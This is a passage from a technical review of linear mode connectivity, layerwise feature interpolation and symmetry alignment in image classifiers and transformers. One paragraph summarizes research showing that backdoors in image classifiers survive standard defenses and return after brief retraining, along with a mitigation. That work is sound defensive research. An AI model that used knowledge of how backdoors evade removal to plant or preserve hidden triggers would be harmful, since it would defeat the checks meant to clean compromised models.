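| Dataset | Terms added to cross-entropy | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomized | Photograph randomized |
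|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neither | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| | Invariance only | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| | Barrier only | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| | Both | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Neither | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| | Invariance only | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| | Barrier only | 35.7 | 64.2 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| | Both | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| Dominoes | Neither | 76.6 | 96.6 | 42.7 | 58.7 |
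| | Invariance only | 77.4 | 94.2 | 65.8 | 29.2 |
| | Barrier only | 74.6 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| | Both | 71.5 | 70.0 | 59.2 | 12.1 |

Lubana and colleagues conclude that a network can't break its reliance on the cue without the barrier term. This is true on CIFAR-100, where the invariance term alone barely helped. But on CIFAR-10, the invariance term alone raised accuracy with randomized cues from 27.7% to 72.1%, as high as with both terms. The network still relied on the cue to some extent, since it was much more accurate with the cue than without it.

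The barrier term alone worked nearly as well as the full method on CIFAR-10, but it failed on Dominoes, where the cue is a picture of clothing. The network classified 74.6% of photographs correctly without the clothing and 28.2% with it. Lubana and colleagues explain that without the invariance term, a network can become anti-correlated with the cue and avoid the class that the cue indicates.

The results don't fit this explanation very well. Accuracy was slightly higher with matching clothing than with random clothing, which matches the photograph only about a tenth of the time. If the network avoided the class indicated by the clothing, matching clothing should have lowered accuracy far more than random clothing did. Only the networks whose original data had more cue images show signs of avoidance. Those trained with 80% and 90% cue images picked the class indicated by the clothing about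 7% and 6% of the time, a little below chance.

It seems more likely that any clothing disrupted the network. That would be an easy way to lower L_B, because failing on every image with clothing raises the loss on the original data. The network stopped using the clothing to predict the class, so its mechanism changed, but it didn't learn to ignore the clothing.

These results are weak evidence for the conjecture because L_B penalizes good performance on cue images as well as the absence of a barrier. A cleaner test would raise the loss only in the middle of the line and keep the new network's loss on the original images low. The new network could then keep using the cue even with a barrier between it and the original network. If it did, and no symmetry could remove the barrier, the conjecture would be false. Lubana and colleagues did not include this test in their ablations.

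The closest result to a counterexample comes from CIFAR-100 with the cue in 90% of images. With the barrier term alone, the network still picked the class indicated by the cue 45.6% of the time. If a barrier formed, the networks on both sides of it relied heavily on the cue.

### Later attempts to escape a shortcut

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) presents connectivity-based fine-tuning as a way to make models rely on stable relationships instead of spurious ones. But the evidence for it comes from small images with artificial cues. Later researchers have tried other ways to move a network away from a learned shortcut.

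*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) studied image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker. Several standard defenses appeared to remove the backdoor, but it returned after a little further training on images with the trigger. An error barrier separated each cleaned network from the original, so a barrier did not show that the backdoor had been permanently removed.

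The point along the line where the trigger began to work was more informative. For most defenses, the trigger worked on over 20% of images once the original network made up more than half of the mixture. For a network fine-tuned on real trigger images with correct labels, which resisted the further training, the trigger hardly worked until the original's share exceeded 80%. Min and colleagues therefore developed a method that computes each training step at a point shifted toward the original network. With this method, the trigger worked on only about 4% to 5% of CIFAR-10 images after the same further training.

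Another approach compares what networks use in the input. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) trains two networks in parallel and penalizes the second for relying on the parts of the image that matter most to the first. This should help if the first relies mainly on a spurious cue, but it could also steer the second away from useful features.

Both approaches need some indication of what to avoid, such as trigger images or a second network that takes the shortcut. Yunis tried to find new features without knowing the cue or having any clean images. The test images joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a truck. Ordinary networks learn the digits and ignore the photographs.

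After training a network, Yunis took the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix W and trained a new network that could not use them. If the columns of V are the blocked directions, each gradient step becomes

∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ).

Each round blocked three more directions per matrix. At first, swapping the digits made the networks err nearly every time, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced error rates above 60%, so the networks had come to rely on the photographs. The networks' error on ordinary test pictures also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify than the digits.

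The method brought little benefit for larger image classifiers. Yunis trained groups of networks on ImageNet and tested how well a simple classifier could use their combined features to sort CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy was 30.4% with blocked directions and 29.8% with ordinary training from different random starts. Networks within a group also represented images about as similarly under either method. Yunis suspects that the blocked networks had relearned the same features, perhaps with the neurons in a different order, which would mean that the method separated the networks' weights without changing their mechanisms.

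Directly penalizing similar representations raised the accuracy to 35.7%, but the improvement didn't carry over to language models. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 with ordinary training from different random starts. Other methods, such as giving more weight to words that earlier models had predicted badly, reached 7.65 at best, which was not clearly better given the variation between runs.

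The penalty made the language models' representations less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed similar. Yunis infers that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much.

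## Image classifiers whose features also interpolate, layer by layer

The loss is a single number at each point on the line between two networks, and networks that work quite differently inside can have the same loss. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) also looked at the features, the values each layer passes to the next. They found that when two image classifiers were linearly connected, a network with their averaged weights had features close to the average of their features in nearly every layer. This match might be better evidence of a shared mechanism than a flat loss alone.

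### A condition on every layer

Let f^(ℓ)(θ) be the features in layer ℓ of a network with weights θ, and let θ(α) be the interpolated weights, as before. Networks A and B have layerwise linear feature connectivity on a dataset if, for every layer ℓ and every α between 0 and 1, there is a positive number c such that

c · f^(ℓ)(θ(α)) = (1 − α) f^(ℓ)(θ_A) + α f^(ℓ)(θ_B).

The interpolated network's features must point in the same direction as the average of its parents' features, but they can be larger or smaller by a factor of c.

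The layerwise condition is much stronger than a flat loss curve. In a layer with 512 neurons, it fixes all 512 values for each image up to a common factor. If the loss curve is merely flat, the network at the midpoint might still classify images in a way that neither parent uses. The layerwise condition rules this out, because the features at the midpoint must be a mixture of the parents' features.

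The condition also limits the error along the line. If A and B each misclassify at most a fraction e of the images, every network between them misclassifies at most 2e. To prove this, Zhou and colleagues look at the last layer, whose features are the class scores. If both networks classify an image correctly, the correct class has the highest score in each, so it also has the highest score in any weighted average of the two. The interpolated network's scores are this average divided by c, which doesn't change which class is highest. The interpolated network can therefore be wrong only on images that A or B gets wrong, which are at most 2e of the total.

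This bound is only useful when both networks are very accurate. Two of the ResNet-20 networks in the experiments had error rates of 8.69% and 8.58%, so the lemma guarantees only that the error of the networks interpolated between them stays below about 17.3%. The barrier could still be well above the 2% threshold of Frankle and colleagues. In principle the error can double, because a confident mistake by one network can outweigh a less confident correct answer from the other.

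### Comparing directions

The experiments needed pairs of networks that were already linearly connected. Some pairs shared the start of their training, and others were trained separately and then aligned by permuting their neurons. The simplest architecture was the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer.

| Network | Dataset | Source of the connection |
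|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Same random starting weights, or permutation |
| MLP | CIFAR-10 | Permutation |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | First 5 of 160 passes shared |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | First 5 of 160 passes shared |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | Permutation |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet | First 14 of 90 passes shared |

Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between the interpolated network's features and the weighted average of its parents' features for every test image and layer, at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was close to 1 at all three values of α, with little variation between images. The two feature vectors also had nearly the same length in most cases, so c was usually close to 1.

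A high cosine would be trivial if A and B had the same features, so the researchers also computed the cosine between A's features and B's. It was clearly below 1. The two networks represented the images differently, and the interpolated network's features lay between theirs.

Zhou and colleagues also made the comparison for independently trained pairs that were not linearly connected, though only at the midpoint. The interpolated features of these pairs deviated from the average far more than those of connected pairs. They conclude from these results that the layerwise property consistently occurs together with linear mode connectivity.

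The evidence from permuted networks is more limited than the evidence from networks with a shared start. ResNets were the only permuted convolutional networks in the study, because permutation had not connected VGG networks. The researchers followed Ainsworth and colleagues in making these ResNets 32 times as wide as usual, and they used a different kind of normalization. The extra width matters because width affects what a high cosine means.

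### Two conditions that produce the property

Zhou and colleagues trace the property to two conditions, one on the weights and features and one on the ReLU function. Let H_A and H_B be the features entering a given layer of networks A and B, and let W_A and W_B be that layer's weights. We can ignore the biases, since averaging the weights also averages the biases.

Suppose that the features entering the layer already interpolate, so the interpolated network receives (1 − α)H_A + αH_B. It multiplies them by its own weights:

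[(1 − α)W_A + αW_B] · [(1 − α)H_A + αH_B]
= (1 − α)²W_A H_A + α²W_B H_B + α(1 − α)(W_A H_B + W_B H_A).

The first two terms apply each network's weights to its own features. The last one applies each network's weights to the other network's features. The first condition, commutativity, says that this exchange makes no difference to the sum:

W_A H_B + W_B H_A = W_A H_A + W_B H_B.

After this substitution, W_A H_A has coefficient (1 − α)² + α(1 − α) = 1 − α, and W_B H_B has coefficient α² + α(1 − α) = α. The layer therefore computes (1 − α)W_A H_A + αW_B H_B, the weighted average of the two parents' pre-ReLU outputs.

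The second condition, weak additivity, says that ReLU preserves this average. If u_A and u_B are the values that enter ReLU in the two networks, then

relu((1 − α)u_A + αu_B) = (1 − α)relu(u_A) + α relu(u_B).

The layer's output features then interpolate too. Both networks receive the same images, so the argument applies to the first layer and then to each later layer in turn, which gives the layerwise property with c = 1. The conditions hold only approximately in real networks, and Zhou and colleagues think the accumulated errors are why these networks need the factor c.

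Moving all the terms of the commutativity condition to one side gives

(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0.

This holds if the two networks have the same weights or the same features in that layer, but it can also hold when both differ. For example, a neuron with two inputs could have weights W_A = (2, 1) and W_B = (1, 1) and input features H_A = (3, 5) and H_B = (3, 4). The weights differ only for the first input and the features only for the second. Network A computes 2·3 + 5 = 11 and network B computes 3 + 4 = 7. The network at the midpoint has weights (1.5, 1) and features (3, 4.5), so it computes 9, the average of 11 and 7.

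Weak additivity constrains each neuron more strictly. It holds exactly if the values entering ReLU have the same sign in both networks, or if one of them is zero. For example, the average of 2 and −1 is 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU first gives 2 and 0, whose average is 1. So unless one network's value is zero, a neuron has to switch on for the same images in both networks. Lubana and colleagues derived a similar requirement in their proof for networks with one hidden layer.

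The two ReLU networks that differ only in neuron order violate both conditions. The hidden neurons receive (x, −x) in one network and (−x, x) in the other, so the inputs to corresponding neurons have opposite signs. In the output layer, the product (W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) is 4x. Both conditions hold once the neurons are put in the same order.

To test the conditions on trained networks, Zhou and colleagues used the distance ‖u − v‖²/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 0 for identical vectors and 2 for perpendicular vectors of equal length. Connected pairs nearly satisfied weak additivity, while independently trained pairs did not. The connected pairs also nearly satisfied commutativity, even though their weights and features often differed substantially. In these cases, the product of the weight and feature differences was small although neither difference was, as in the example with 11 and 7. The researchers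 left out the first layer, where commutativity holds automatically because both networks receive the same images.

### Weight matching and activation matching

The derivation also helps explain why permutation alignment works. Reordering network B's neurons replaces its weights W_B in layer ℓ with P_ℓ W_B P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ and its incoming features H_B with P_{ℓ−1}H_B, where P_ℓ is the matrix that reorders layer ℓ. Commutativity between A and the reordered network becomes

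(W_A − P_ℓ W_B P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ)(H_A − P_{ℓ−1}H_B) = 0.

Ainsworth and colleagues had proposed two ways to choose the reordering, each of which reduces one of these factors. Weight matching minimizes the squared distance between the two networks' weights, which is the first factor summed over the layers. It needs no data, but the choices for neighboring layers depend on each other, because reordering one layer's neurons also rearranges the weights that the next layer applies to them. Activation matching, which Lubana and colleagues used, minimizes the squared distance between the two networks' features on the same images, which is the second factor.

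The size of the product can't exceed the product of the two sizes, so it's enough to make either factor small. Minimizing the product itself would be more direct, but Zhou and colleagues show that this leads to quadratic assignment problems. These are NP-hard, so no efficient general method for solving them is known.

But even after matching, neither factor is close to zero. Part of the explanation may be that trained weight matrices have approximately low rank, so they respond strongly to features in a few directions and hardly at all to the rest. If two networks' features differ mainly in directions that the next layer barely responds to, the difference has little effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that alignment can fail for narrow networks and for networks early in training because their weights are often not approximately low-rank.

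This explanation would fit with a shared mechanism, since a difference that the next layer ignores doesn't affect the network's output. But commutativity doesn't require the two layers to ignore the same differences. In the example with two inputs, commutativity holds even though network A gives the first input twice as much weight as network B does.

### Feeding one network's features to the other

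A more demanding test is to run an image through the first layers of network A and pass the result to the remaining layers of network B. Brown and colleagues did this with BERT models, and Zhou and colleagues did it with image classifiers that shared the early part of their training. The hybrid works well if B's next layer responds to A's features almost as it does to B's, that is, if W_B H_A ≈ W_B H_B. The table gives error rates in percent. The last two columns are the lowest and highest error among hybrids that switched networks at different layers.

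| Network | Dataset | A | B | Best hybrid | Worst hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 1.90 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.87 | 7.10 | 6.88 | 11.84 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 8.69 | 8.58 | 8.99 | 13.35 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the hybrids perform much like the original networks and that the two networks encode similar information. This is right for many layers, but the worst ResNet-20 hybrid made about 55% more mistakes than the original networks. The experiment also leaves out networks connected by permutation, which would be more interesting because they have no shared history.

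*Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023) makes a stronger claim, that if two networks A and B are linearly connected after permutation, they have functionally equivalent features. This means that one can apply an invertible transformation, such as a reordering, to B's features, feed the result into A's next layer, and get a transformed version of B's next features. The paper presents this version of the sufficiency claim as a theorem.

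The proof has a gap. It assumes the layerwise property with c = 1, because researchers had observed it alongside linear connectivity, and derives (W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0. It then concludes that A's layer and B's layer give the same result for B's features, meaning W_A H_B = W_B H_B. This doesn't follow, because in the example with two inputs the product is zero but W_A H_B = 2·3 + 4 = 10 and W_B H_B = 7. The problem is even clearer in the first layer. Both networks receive the same images, so the product is always zero there, and the conclusion would require the first layers of any two connected networks to respond identically to every image.

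Chen and colleagues mostly experimented on duplicate neurons within a single network. In one experiment, they swapped nearly equivalent neurons in a VGG-16 and interpolated between the original network and the reordered copy. Accuracy hardly changed along the line, so reordering neurons need not create a barrier if the swapped neurons do nearly the same thing.

### Linear features with different cues

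Two networks can satisfy the layerwise property while using different features of the input. The linear model with two cues satisfies it exactly, with c = 1, because its only layer is linear and both networks receive the same input. This holds on any dataset, including one where the spurious cue points to the wrong label.

A full-sized network before and after last-layer retraining also has layerwise linear feature connectivity. The hidden features are identical, and the class scores are a linear function of the retrained weights, so the scores interpolate exactly. The bird classifiers of Kirichenko and colleagues therefore have this property even though they use different generalization strategies, so neither the property nor a low barrier is sufficient for a shared mechanism.

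It isn't necessary either, at least before accounting for symmetries. Suppose network B is a copy of A in which one ReLU neuron has doubled input weights and halved output weights. Both networks compute the same function by the same steps. At the midpoint, this neuron's input weights are 1.5 times as large as in A and its output weights are 0.75 times as large, so it contributes 1.125 times as much as in A. If the other neurons' contributions are unchanged, the class scores will generally not be proportional to those of A and B.

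The networks in each pair from the 2023 experiments trained on the same kind of data, and Zhou and colleagues evaluated them on ordinary test images, so we don't know whether the two networks in any pair used different generalization strategies. A useful next experiment would test whether features also interpolate layer by layer between networks that rely on different planted cues, like those of Lubana and colleagues, but have a low barrier between them.

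### Two functions side by side

Very wide networks can have linearly interpolating features at the midpoint for a reason other than commutativity. Ito and colleagues connected such networks without permutation and found that the midpoint features pointed almost exactly along the average of the parents' features, even though commutativity failed badly in every layer after the first.

In place of commutativity, they found that each network's weights almost ignored the other network's features, so W_A H_B ≈ 0 and W_B H_A ≈ 0. The mixed term in the expansion above then disappears. Each layer multiplies A's contribution by another factor of 1 − α and B's by another factor of α, which gives

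f^(ℓ)(θ(α)) = (1 − α)^ℓ f^(ℓ)(θ_A) + α^ℓ f^(ℓ)(θ_B).

At α = 0.5 the two factors are equal, so the features point in the same direction as the average and pass the cosine test. However, the averaged network is running two nearly separate functions side by side. This is almost the opposite of what commutativity describes, because if the mixed terms are zero, commutativity can hold only if W_A H_A + W_B H_B is also zero.

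Measurements away from the midpoint can distinguish the two cases. At α = 0.25, the third-layer factors are 0.75³ ≈ 0.42 for A and 0.25³ ≈ 0.016 for B, which gives A about 96% of the total weight, compared with 75% under the layerwise property. The features also shrink at the midpoint, where those in the third layer are a quarter as long as the average of the two networks' features, unless normalization restores their length. The connected pairs of Zhou and colleagues had high cosines at 0.25 and 0.75, so their features don't seem to combine this way.

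These results contradict the claim that the layerwise property appears whenever two networks are linearly connected, because the wide networks were connected but probably lacked the property. The effect also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. With a much weaker penalty, large barriers appeared between VGG-11 networks and between ResNet-20 networks, and the features in deeper layers no longer lined up with the average.

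Ito and colleagues also show that ReLU can look nearly linear for statistical reasons. For two long lists u and v of independent random numbers from a bell curve, the cosine between relu(u + v) and relu(u) + relu(v) approaches 0.93, even though their entries have opposite signs half the time. A cosine of 0.93 in a test of weak additivity is therefore not evidence that neurons activate for the same images in both networks. The wide networks scored above 0.93, which the researchers attribute partly to different neurons being active in the two networks. If a neuron is active in one network and close to zero in the other, ReLU preserves the average almost exactly.

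### Networks fine-tuned for different tasks

Features can also interpolate between networks that have learned to do different things. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network on different tasks and found that

f^(ℓ)(θ(α)) ≈ (1 − α) f^(ℓ)(θ_A) + α f^(ℓ)(θ_B)

in the layers they examined. They call this Cross-Task Linearity. It is the layerwise property without the factor c, extended to networks with different training data.

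One experiment used MLPs pretrained on handwritten digits and fine-tuned on digits rotated by different angles. Another used ResNet-18 networks pretrained and fine-tuned on separate groups of five classes from CIFAR-100. Further experiments used publicly available vision transformers and T5 language models that other researchers had fine-tuned. The interpolated features closely matched the average of the two fine-tuned networks' features in direction and length, while the two networks' features differed from each other.

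The 2024 paper describes this as feature connectivity without linear mode connectivity. That depends on a definition of linear mode connectivity in which both networks must have about the same loss, and a network fine-tuned for one task may do badly on the other. By the definition of a barrier that subtracts the weighted average of the two losses, the connection is still there. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's outputs, so if the outputs interpolate exactly,

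L(θ(α)) ≤ (1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B),

and there is no barrier. Zhou and colleagues prove the special case in which the two losses are equal. Real networks satisfy the property only approximately, so a small barrier is still possible.

In another of their experiments, they took features from the ninth block of two vision transformers fine-tuned for different tasks, averaged them, and fed the average into the remaining blocks of the pretrained network. The resulting network had comparable accuracy on both tasks. With features from only one of the fine-tuned networks, it could do only that network's task. The two networks' features therefore carried different information, and averaging combined it.

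The researchers then used ResNet-18 networks to look for the cause. Longer pretraining brought the features closer to exact interpolation, as did adding pretraining images to the fine-tuning data. Longer fine-tuning had little effect, and making the two fine-tuning datasets more alike, by replacing images from one with images from the other, changed almost nothing.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that linear features indicate a shared mechanism. Networks trained on more similar data should usually learn more similar mechanisms, so the property should have become stronger. The property seems to depend more on the network the two copies started from than on what they learned afterward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the features may already have been too close to linear to improve much.

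A bound in the same paper suggests that geometry may be enough to explain the property. For a single output f whose curvature is at most λ, the deviation from exact interpolation satisfies

|f(θ(α)) − (1 − α)f(θ_A) − αf(θ_B)| ≤ α(1 − α)(λ/2)‖θ_A − θ_B‖² + higher-order terms.

This is because f near the two networks is approximately the sum of a constant, a linear term and a quadratic term. The constant and linear terms interpolate exactly, so the leading deviation comes only from the quadratic term. In experiments, the deviation correlated strongly with the bound. Singh and colleagues' estimate of the loss barrier also includes curvature and squared distance. Two networks that are close together in a region of low curvature will have features that interpolate nearly linearly, whether or not the networks rely on the same cues.

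Fine-tuned networks are still not linear functions of their weights. Zhou and colleagues discuss earlier work by Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, who replaced fine-tuned networks with their linear approximations around the pretrained weights and found that performance dropped. The nonlinear part of the change therefore matters for the task, even though it mostly disappears when comparing interpolated features with averaged ones.

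### Language models since 2025

The T5 experiments were a first step beyond images, but Zhou and colleagues left a thorough study of large language models to future work. Since then, researchers seem to have used the idea more than tested it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) cites both papers by Zhou and colleagues to explain why layers from separately fine-tuned language models can be combined into a working model. *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) uses the linearity of parts of a language model to improve merging, which combines the weights of models with different skills.

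*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) studies the mixed term that remains when features don't interpolate exactly. It finds that interference between merged models depends on the direction of this term, not its size. A small deviation can do harm if later layers are sensitive to its direction. So even an interpolated network whose features have a cosine close to 1 with the average may behave differently from what the average would suggest.

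All these language models began as copies of one pretrained model, and that alone could make their features interpolate. A more informative test would use models that were pretrained separately. The method in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li, 2026) makes such a test more practical. It adjusts the weights of both models, without changing the functions they compute, until the line between them has low loss. For medium-sized language models, it brought the loss barrier on Wikipedia text close to zero. Measuring the features at several values of α along those lines would show whether the two models' computations combine layer by layer or just run side by side.

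## Barriers between transformers that may compute alike

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if no symmetry can remove the barrier between them. Researchers can't try every symmetry, so they report the barrier that remains after one alignment method. The method may cover the wrong family of symmetries, its search may miss the best alignment, or averaging may weaken the activations inside the interpolated network. Any of these could leave a barrier between two networks that compute the same way.

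Transformers are a good place to look for such barriers because they have many symmetries besides neuron order. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes recent work as finding that linear connectivity usually fails for the raw weights but often appears once the networks are aligned to account for symmetries. Alignment doesn't change what either network computes, so a difference in mechanism can't explain the part of a barrier that alignment removes, though it might explain the rest. Most of the transformers in these experiments differ only in their random seeds. No one has shown that such pairs share a mechanism, so a barrier between them is not yet a counterexample to the necessity claim.

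### Weight changes that leave attention unchanged

For each word or image patch, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers contain several heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream by a matrix W_Q to get queries and by W_K to get keys, and the dot product of a query and a key determines how much information passes between two positions. These dot products depend only on W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, one can therefore replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, because

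(W_Q M)(W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

The matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what information the head passes on, have the same freedom.

Averaging the weights of two networks does not preserve the products of their query and key weights. Suppose a one-dimensional head has query weight 2 and key weight 3 in one network, and 6 and 1 in the other. Both products are 6, but the averaged weights are 4 and 2, whose product is 8. Reordering neurons can't help, since there is only one.

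Tran and colleagues proved in 2025 that nearly all attention layers have no symmetries other than these matrices and the order of the heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* extends the result to rotary position encoding, which many current language models use. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. This rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so the head stays the same only if M commutes with the rotation. In a 64-dimensional head, this reduces the number of adjustable values in M from 4,096 to 64.

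The residual stream can have a rotational symmetry. Many transformers divide the stream by its length before a layer reads it, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Rotating everything the network writes to the stream, then undoing the rotation wherever a layer reads it, can therefore leave the network's output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses this symmetry to align networks. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, often allow only reordering of their neurons.

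Ignoring a single symmetry can make a barrier arbitrarily large. For example, if a network computes w₂w₁x and its task is to output x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both solve it. Their average, (5.5, 0.55), outputs about 3x, so the squared loss at x = 1 is about 4.1. With (100, 0.01) in place of (10, 0.1), the loss is about 600. Zhao and colleagues prove that the barrier can grow without limit in any network that allows such rescaling between its last two layers and can fit the data perfectly. Under a mild extra condition, the barrier remains unbounded even after the best reordering of the neurons between those layers.

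These networks compute the same function by the same steps, so the necessity claim is false if reordering is the only symmetry we allow. Zhao and colleagues cite Lubana and colleagues for the claim that a lack of linear connectivity indicates reliance on different attributes, but they omit the clause about symmetries, which their own examples show is needed.

Ordinary training may rarely produce such extreme pairs. Zhao and colleagues prove that limiting the size of the weights also limits the barrier between rescaled copies, and they suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of perfect solutions. This supports Entezari and colleagues' decision to ignore rescaling, but it doesn't cover the matrices inside attention heads.

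### Barriers before and after wider alignment

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) aligned five separately pretrained BERT models using only reordering, matching neurons whose activations correlated. All layers add to the same residual stream, so the whole network must share one ordering of the stream, and this limits the possible alignments. The barriers were consistently lower than with averaging without reordering, but they did not disappear.

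Theus and colleagues compared reordering with rotation. They trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and two small GPT-2 models on a collection of books, changing only the random seed within each group. Their strongest method, learned matching, starts from the alignment found by weight matching and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. It uses only transformations that preserve the network's function. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

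| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

In the last three rows, the CIFAR-10 barrier reaches zero only when the symmetries include rotations of the residual stream and the search uses the better method, learned matching. Learned matching without rotations leaves a barrier of 0.45, and weight matching with rotations leaves one of 0.36.

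A barrier of 0.41 remained between the GPT-2 models. With a barrier that high, an interpolated model gives the correct next token about a third less probability, on a geometric average, than the two original models. The models may compute differently, or a better alignment may exist.

Learned matching also makes a low barrier harder to interpret. A rotation of a 256-dimensional stream has 32,640 adjustable values, and the method chooses them to lower the loss between the two networks. With that much freedom, the method might also connect networks that work differently. Theus and colleagues say alignment reveals the networks' underlying functional equivalence, which assumes the sufficiency claim. They did not try to align networks with known differences, such as reliance on different planted cues.

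*Functional Equivalence in Attention* isolates the effect of the matrices inside the heads. In one experiment, the researchers took trained transformers with six layers and four heads per layer, replaced the first attention layer with random weights, and retrained only that layer. Repeating this from different random weights gave networks that differed only in that layer. Reordering the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier between these networks, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also aligning the matrices inside the heads left 7% to 12%. Most of the barrier therefore came from differences in the matrices that don't affect what the layer computes.

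The method worked less well when the researchers retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers from random weights. The networks were then linearly connected only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or large text collections such as WikiText-103. The paper suggests that larger models and datasets make the loss surface too complex for linear connectivity.

The alignment method may be a better explanation for the barrier, at least for text. The researchers used ordinary weight matching for the feed-forward layers and apparently did not rotate the residual stream. Li's method, which transforms both models, nearly removed the barrier between medium-sized language models. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* also acknowledges that no one has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, or a general way to prove that an alignment is the best one.

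Transformers separated by a barrier on the straight line can still be connected by a curved low-loss path. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found such paths between independently trained networks, including small transformers, without any alignment. They also report that a bug in the original script limited the 2018 study by Garipov and colleagues to networks that were close together, but their own results support that study's broader conclusion about curved paths.

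### Good alignments that the search misses

We can tell that a search has missed a good alignment only if we know that one exists. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* gives an example of a known good alignment. The researchers trained two VGG-16 image classifiers independently on CIFAR-10 and saved copies throughout training. They found a reordering that aligned the final networks and applied it to the earlier copies. The error barrier between the trained networks was about 70 percentage points without alignment, but with this reordering it was only 3 to 8 points at every stage.

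Weight matching failed to align copies of the two networks from before about the 80th pass through the data, even though the reordering from the end of training worked on them. Someone with only the early copies might have concluded that the networks were fundamentally different. The likely reason is that weight matching depends on large weights, which appear late in training. Deleting the smallest weights had no effect on the method, but deleting weights at random made it worse.

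The barrier between two networks can also depend on the choice of alignment. When the researchers aligned networks A and B separately to a third network C, the barrier between A and B was much higher than when they aligned them directly. This barrier shrank as the networks became wider. Neither network's mechanisms changed between the two cases, so the difference came entirely from the alignment.

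Another of their experiments suggests that matched neurons have similar functions. The researchers repeatedly trained network A and removed its smallest weights, then recorded which weights remained. They aligned network B to A, kept the same pattern of weights in B, and retrained it from an earlier point. B reached its full accuracy with about 7% of its weights. Without alignment, the pattern did not preserve B's accuracy at any level of pruning. This is more direct evidence of shared structure than a low barrier, although two networks could depend on the same connections and use them differently.

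The barrier measured between transformers also depends on where the search for an alignment starts. When Theus and colleagues started learned matching from weight matching, the barrier on CIFAR-10 disappeared within two passes through the data. A barrier remained after 15 passes when they started with no alignment, even though the method could use the same transformations.

Attention heads allow a more complete check because four heads have only 24 possible orders. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* compares the order its method picked with all the others. On average, the chosen order ranked between second and fifth for lowest loss barrier, depending on the setting. Its barrier exceeded the lowest one by only about 2% to 5% of the difference between the best alignment and no alignment. But 12 heads have about 479 million possible orders, so researchers can't check them all in larger models.

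### Averaged activations that barely vary

Even with the best reordering, averaging can weaken the signals inside a network. *REPAIR* explains this for a neuron in the first layer, where the averaged network's value before the nonlinear function is exactly the average of its parents' values. Suppose the neuron's value has variance σ² in each parent and the two values have correlation ρ. At the midpoint, the variance is

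½(1 + ρ)σ².

If the neurons matched perfectly, their correlation ρ would be 1 and the variance would stay the same. Matched neurons typically had a correlation of about 0.4, so the variance fell by 30%. If every layer lost the same share, only about 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers.

Deeper layers don't follow this formula exactly, but the variance in the last layers of an averaged VGG or ResNet-50 was less than a tenth of that in its parents. A network whose last layers respond almost identically to every image can't classify images well.

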